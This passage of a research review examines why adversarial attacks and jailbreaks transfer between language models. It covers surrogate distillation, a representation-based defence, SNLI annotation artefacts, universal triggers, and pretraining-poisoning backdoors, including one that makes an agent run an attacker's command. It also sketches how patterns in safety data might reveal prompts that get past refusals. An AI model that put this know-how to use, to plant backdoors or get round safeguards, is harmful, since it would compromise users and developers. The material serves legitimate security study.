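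If the target is a fine-tuned version of a model that anyone can download, an attacker can start the surrogate from the same model. Training it on the target's harmless answers might then pass on effects of the target's fine-tuning that aren't visible in those answers. The attacker has no such starting point when the target is a closed model with its own pretraining run, so most of what the surrogate learns from the target's outputs has to be present in the text itself.

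Angell and colleagues' pairs all belong to the second group, so subliminal learning probably doesn't explain their results. A more ordinary explanation for the role-play example is that the student's training data included thousands of its own refusals of plain requests, and training on these may have made it refuse the role-play as well. Angell and colleagues confirmed that without the refusals the student stopped refusing altogether. The example would be more convincing with a second student trained on the same refusals and another model's harmless answers.

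### Does pushing models apart prevent transfer?

If similar representations cause transfer, making them less similar should prevent it. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) built a defence on this idea in *AnchorRep*. They first compared how similar two models' representations were with how well suffixes transferred between them. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), records how similarly each model encodes every pair of prompts, then compares the two models' records. It is 1 if the records match up to scale and 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they used harmful prompts.

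The table gives rank correlations between similarity and transfer:

| Measure of similarity | Models in the same family | Models in different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| Variance explained | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| Representational similarity analysis | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Distance ratio | +0.57 | −0.30 |

Within families, more similar models shared more attacks, but across families they shared fewer on all four measures. Wertheizer and colleagues emphasise the within-family result, but an attacker targeting a closed commercial model nearly always has to use a surrogate from a different family.

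The samples are small. The researchers compared 20 models but excluded outliers from these correlations, leaving 12 models according to the paper's text and 13 according to its table. They sorted the models into three "architecturally coherent" families, Mistral, Llama and Eastern, rather than grouping them by developer. There could be as few as 18 same-family pairs among 12 models, or 22 among 13, and the pairs aren't independent because each model appears in several of them. A correlation of 0.91 is still unlikely to be chance, but it could easily depend on which models counted as outliers and how the researchers divided the families.

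The negative correlations don't prove that similarity protects a model from other families' attacks. Success rates depend on how weak each target is, and weak targets might happen to encode harmful prompts in unusual ways. Angell and colleagues' AUC is less affected by this problem because it measures how well jailbreaks are ranked. Even so, the two studies together make it hard to argue that similarity predicts transfer in every setting.

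The defence works well against transferred suffixes. It adds a small set of trainable weights that push the model's encodings of harmful prompts away from those of a second model, the anchor. Other parts of the training pull these encodings toward refusal and leave those of harmless prompts where they were. Wertheizer and colleagues tested five defended models with 2,000 suffix attacks from 20 source models. At most 1.1% succeeded on any defended model, compared with 36% on Mistral before the defence. On HarmBench prompts, where the undefended models were already fairly resistant, the average success rate fell from 5.3% to 2.7%.

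One of their own checks casts doubt on this explanation, however. They retrained the defended Mistral without the part of the defence that pushes it away from the anchor. Its similarity to the anchor on harmful prompts was then 0.58 instead of 0.28, yet no transferred attack succeeded. But it refused 32 percentage points more harmless requests than the undefended model, compared with 4 points more for the full defence. So in this test, the push toward refusal was enough to stop the attacks even when the model was more similar to the anchor, and the push away from the anchor mainly kept the model usable.

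Wertheizer and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Li, Vu and colleagues as showing that overlap in training data drives both representation similarity and transfer. If that holds for chatbots, representation similarity would be one of the steps by which a shared corpus affects transfer, not a rival explanation.

### What an answer contains

A chatbot's answers contain several kinds of information, and any of them may improve a surrogate trained on those answers.

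One way training on the target's outputs might help is by teaching the surrogate the target's style. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that make a model begin its reply by agreeing to the request. A surrogate that has learned to open its replies the way the target does might therefore give better suffixes, even if the two models have nothing else in common.

Real ChatGPT conversations, such as those in Vicuna's training data, can also include requests that ChatGPT refused, which show roughly where it draws the line. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, changing the safety examples had a larger effect on which prompts worked than a new pretraining run did, so a target's refusals may well be the most useful outputs an attacker could collect. Angell and colleagues deliberately did not use refusals.

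Training on a model's answers also transfers knowledge and skill. A student that learns to follow complicated instructions from a stronger teacher may become able to carry out jailbreaks that used to confuse it. It would then respond the same way as the teacher to more prompts, even if it hadn't inherited any particular weakness.

Researchers could test the effects of style, refusals and answer quality separately by rewriting the teacher's answers in a neutral style, adding or removing its refusals, and using answers of similar quality from another model. None of the experiments above did this, and none compared training a surrogate on the target's outputs with training it on the target's corpus. The gains from distillation look larger than the small benefit that Chang and colleagues found from sharing the target's recipe, but the experiments used different models, prompts and judges, so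 their results aren't directly comparable.

A researcher could compare the two approaches directly with existing models by taking one of Chang and colleagues' 150 models as the target and training a model from a different recipe on its answers. If that surrogate predicted the target's weaknesses better than a separate run on the target's own recipe did, training on outputs would have been more effective than sharing the corpus. Even a small advantage could make outputs the better choice for an attacker, because the 52,000 answers that Angell and colleagues used would come to roughly 16 million tokens at 300 tokens each, compared with 100 billion for one of those pretraining runs.

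## When does the data itself carry the weakness?

Chang and colleagues' models often broke on different prompts, even with the same data recipe. But sometimes a dataset contains a pattern that nearly every model trained on it will learn, and an attacker who knows the pattern can exploit all of those models. Someone may have planted the pattern, or it may be there by accident.

### Accidental clues in an inference dataset

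The best-known accidental case is SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Crowd workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers took shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often added a negative word. To write something that had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they often added a purpose, so a woman selling bamboo sticks became a woman selling them to provide for her family. The researchers call the resulting clues annotation artefacts.

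They measured how strongly a word is tied to a label with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [*p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) · *p*(label))].

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain a certain word, 900 of them are contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. The word and the contradiction label then occur together 2.7 times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is log 2.7, or about 1.

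A classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It must have relied on such clues, because the correct label depends on the premise, which it never saw. Three models that also saw the premises seem to have relied on the same clues. They were right on 92–93% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but on only 69–73% of the others.

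### Fooling several models with one word

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for words that cause a chosen error when added to any input. For SNLI, they looked for single words to put before the hypothesis. They searched using two models with different architectures, ESIM and DA, then tested the words on a third, DA-ELMo, which has DA's architecture but encodes words differently. All three models were trained on SNLI.

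The table shows each model's accuracy before the attack and its average accuracy with the five best words for each label:

| Correct label | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (not used in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.0% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

The attack transferred almost perfectly on entailment. Adding a negative word can change a sentence's meaning, so some of these errors may be more reasonable than they seem. But words with no negative meaning worked about as well.

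Most of the words that worked had a high PMI for the wrong label. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and took three of the words most closely tied to contradiction in the dataset. Each one lowered DA's accuracy on entailment to between 1.5% and 3.8%. An attacker could therefore have found effective words without a surrogate, just by counting words in the training data.

Contradictions were harder to flip. The researchers suspect this is because the models tend to predict entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words, and a fixed word can't increase that overlap for every example.

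The attacker may not need SNLI itself. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI was right 72% of the time on SNLI and 88% of the time on examples written by GPT-4. So a dataset with a different author can contain much the same clues (though SNLI may have been in GPT-4's training data). *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models did poorly on a dataset collected differently. The clues seem to come from the way people or models write examples for the task, which an attacker can imitate without having the target's documents. Researchers are still trying to stop models from learning these clues, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

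### A case that word counts don't explain

Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the model reads a paragraph and finds the answer to a question in it. They added text to the paragraph to make the model give an answer they had chosen. For "who" questions, text prepared on one model worked 48.3% of the time on that model, but 21.9%, 4.2% and 15.4% on three others.

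They then trained the first model again with a different seed and prepared new text that had to work on both versions. The new text's success rate was lower on the original model, at 34.4%, but higher on the other three, at 28.9%, 7.3% and 33.5%. Some of the first text's strength evidently came from quirks of one training run. The benefit was less consistent for "when" and "where" questions, for which four of the six success rates on other models rose and two fell.

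Word counts explained little of these attacks' success. When the researchers built attacks from words that typically occur next to answers, the best was only slightly more effective than inserting the chosen answer alone. The models' common tendency to pick whatever looked like the right type of answer, such as a name for a "who" question, explained more. But the researchers didn't trace this tendency to particular statistics in SQuAD.

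### Weaknesses that someone plants

A poisoned dataset contains documents that someone added so that models trained on it learn an unwanted behaviour. Often the behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The person who planted it knows the trigger, so they don't have to search for it on a surrogate.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such experiment up to that time, which varied the size of the model and the number of poisoned documents. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. For each of these eight setups, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran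 every combination with three seeds, which gave 72 models.

The attack tried to plant a very simple behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

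250 documents were enough to poison both the 600-million-parameter model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and the largest model, where they made up only 0.00016%. Researchers had assumed in earlier experiments that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison. The weakness also appeared under all three seeds. Since each run ends at different weights, this is good evidence that a few documents can give many separately trained models the same weakness.

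Souly and colleagues leave open whether 250 documents could plant more complex behaviours. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They didn't test whether planted behaviours survive realistic post-training.

### Does post-training remove them?

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had examined this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation with clean data. They planted four behaviours in separate models:

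| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Measurable after post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating the private text in its prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Preferring one product, or believing a false fact | No | Yes |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No |

The last row matters most for jailbreaks. When given the trigger, the poisoned models did not give unsafe answers consistently more often than clean ones, although their replies often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly, so a stronger model might keep it.

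In an October preprint, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated planted behaviour, which was to run a command of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models of three sizes with 0.1% poisoned data, then post-trained them on clean data as agents that issue commands on a computer. In one version, the trigger was ordinary-looking text that could occur in a user's own request.

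They trained each model with three seeds. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries:

| Parameters | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% | 30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% | 83.5% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% | 96.7% |

Models trained without the poison never issued the command, so the data caused the weakness. But how often poisoned models issued it varied between runs, especially for the smaller models. On a single try, the rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%. With an unusual string as the trigger, the largest model averaged only 10.5% in 32 tries, and at least one run of the smallest model scored 0.0%.

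The differences between runs also shrank during training. The three 4-billion-parameter models ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% right after pretraining, and from 83.8% to 97.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that base models haven't yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Two runs can therefore have learned the same thing from the data even when a test detects it in only one of them.

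In these experiments the weakness grew with model size, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) had reported the reverse for another behaviour three months earlier. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, they planted a preference for one company or brand over a competitor. With 0.1% poisoned data, base models of every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters preferred the planted choice 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After instruction tuning, the difference was 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest.

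The two results don't necessarily conflict. A preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, which instruction tuning changes directly, while clean post-training data may never contain a backdoor's trigger. The measures also differ, and a weak tendency can easily show up once in 32 tries. Graf and colleagues' largest model was also smaller than two of the three that Hu and colleagues trained.

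Pretraining data can also have lasting effects without any backdoor. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose pretraining data included positive writing about AI systems remained better aligned than the baseline after identical post-training.

### Which weaknesses come back in a new run?

The experiments above differ in how directly they tested whether a weakness comes back when another model trains on the same data. The last row of the table adds Chang and colleagues' results for comparison:

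| Weakness | Separate runs tested | Did the weakness come back? |
|---|---|---|
| Words tied to a label in SNLI | Three models | Yes, at nearly full strength for entailment |
| Text that misleads SQuAD models | A second seed and three other models | Partly |
| Planted gibberish | Three seeds per setup | Yes, with 250 or more documents |
| Planted command with an ordinary trigger | Three seeds per size | Strongly in the largest model, unevenly in the smaller ones |
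| Ready-made jailbreaks | Three runs for each of 25 recipes | 61% of prompts reliable on one run were reliable on another, compared with 75% for copies of one run |

The SNLI row is less direct evidence than it looks, because the three models also differ in design and the researchers didn't retrain each one with new seeds. But if one word defeats models with different designs, a new seed is unlikely to remove the weakness.

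In the earlier example with two-feature spam filters, one extra training message was enough to give every run the same weaknesses. Poisoned documents do something similar by showing the model exactly what to do when the trigger appears. Models that use SNLI are trained on many examples in which a certain word goes with a certain label.

Such a pattern doesn't have to be common. Each of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2% of the contradictions, and the poisoned documents were a far smaller share of their corpora. The pattern's effect seems to depend on the examples being consistent and on little else in the data conflicting with them.

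The difference is one of degree. The planted command worked more than three times as often on one 1.7-billion-parameter model as on another trained on the same poisoned data. An attacker who knew the data would know what to try, but not how often it would work on a particular target.

### Ordinary jailbreaks

Researchers haven't shown that accidental or planted patterns of this kind explain why ordinary jailbreaks transfer. A planted trigger works because someone wrote the response to it into the training data, but most people who write role-play jailbreaks have had no influence on the target's data. Zhang and colleagues tested one jailbreak planted during pretraining, and it didn't measurably survive safety training.

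Patterns in the safety data may be a better place to look for a weakness, because fine-tuning data can teach a model when to stop refusing. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. This worked, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

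Safety data might do the same by accident. If nearly all the examples that a model learns to refuse are phrased in similar ways, it could associate refusal with the phrasing more than with the harm. Developers who use the same model to write their safety examples might then produce similar gaps, much as GPT-4's inference examples contained clues like those in SNLI. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by counting which words and phrasings go with refusal in a public safety dataset, as Gururangan and colleagues did for SNLI's labels, and predicting from the counts alone which prompts will get past a model trained on it. The predictions should then hold for every pretraining run that received the same safety data. Researchers could start with the roughly one dozen prompts that worked reliably on all 150 of Chang and colleagues' models, although some of those may be strong jailbreaks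 that would also work on models trained on other data.
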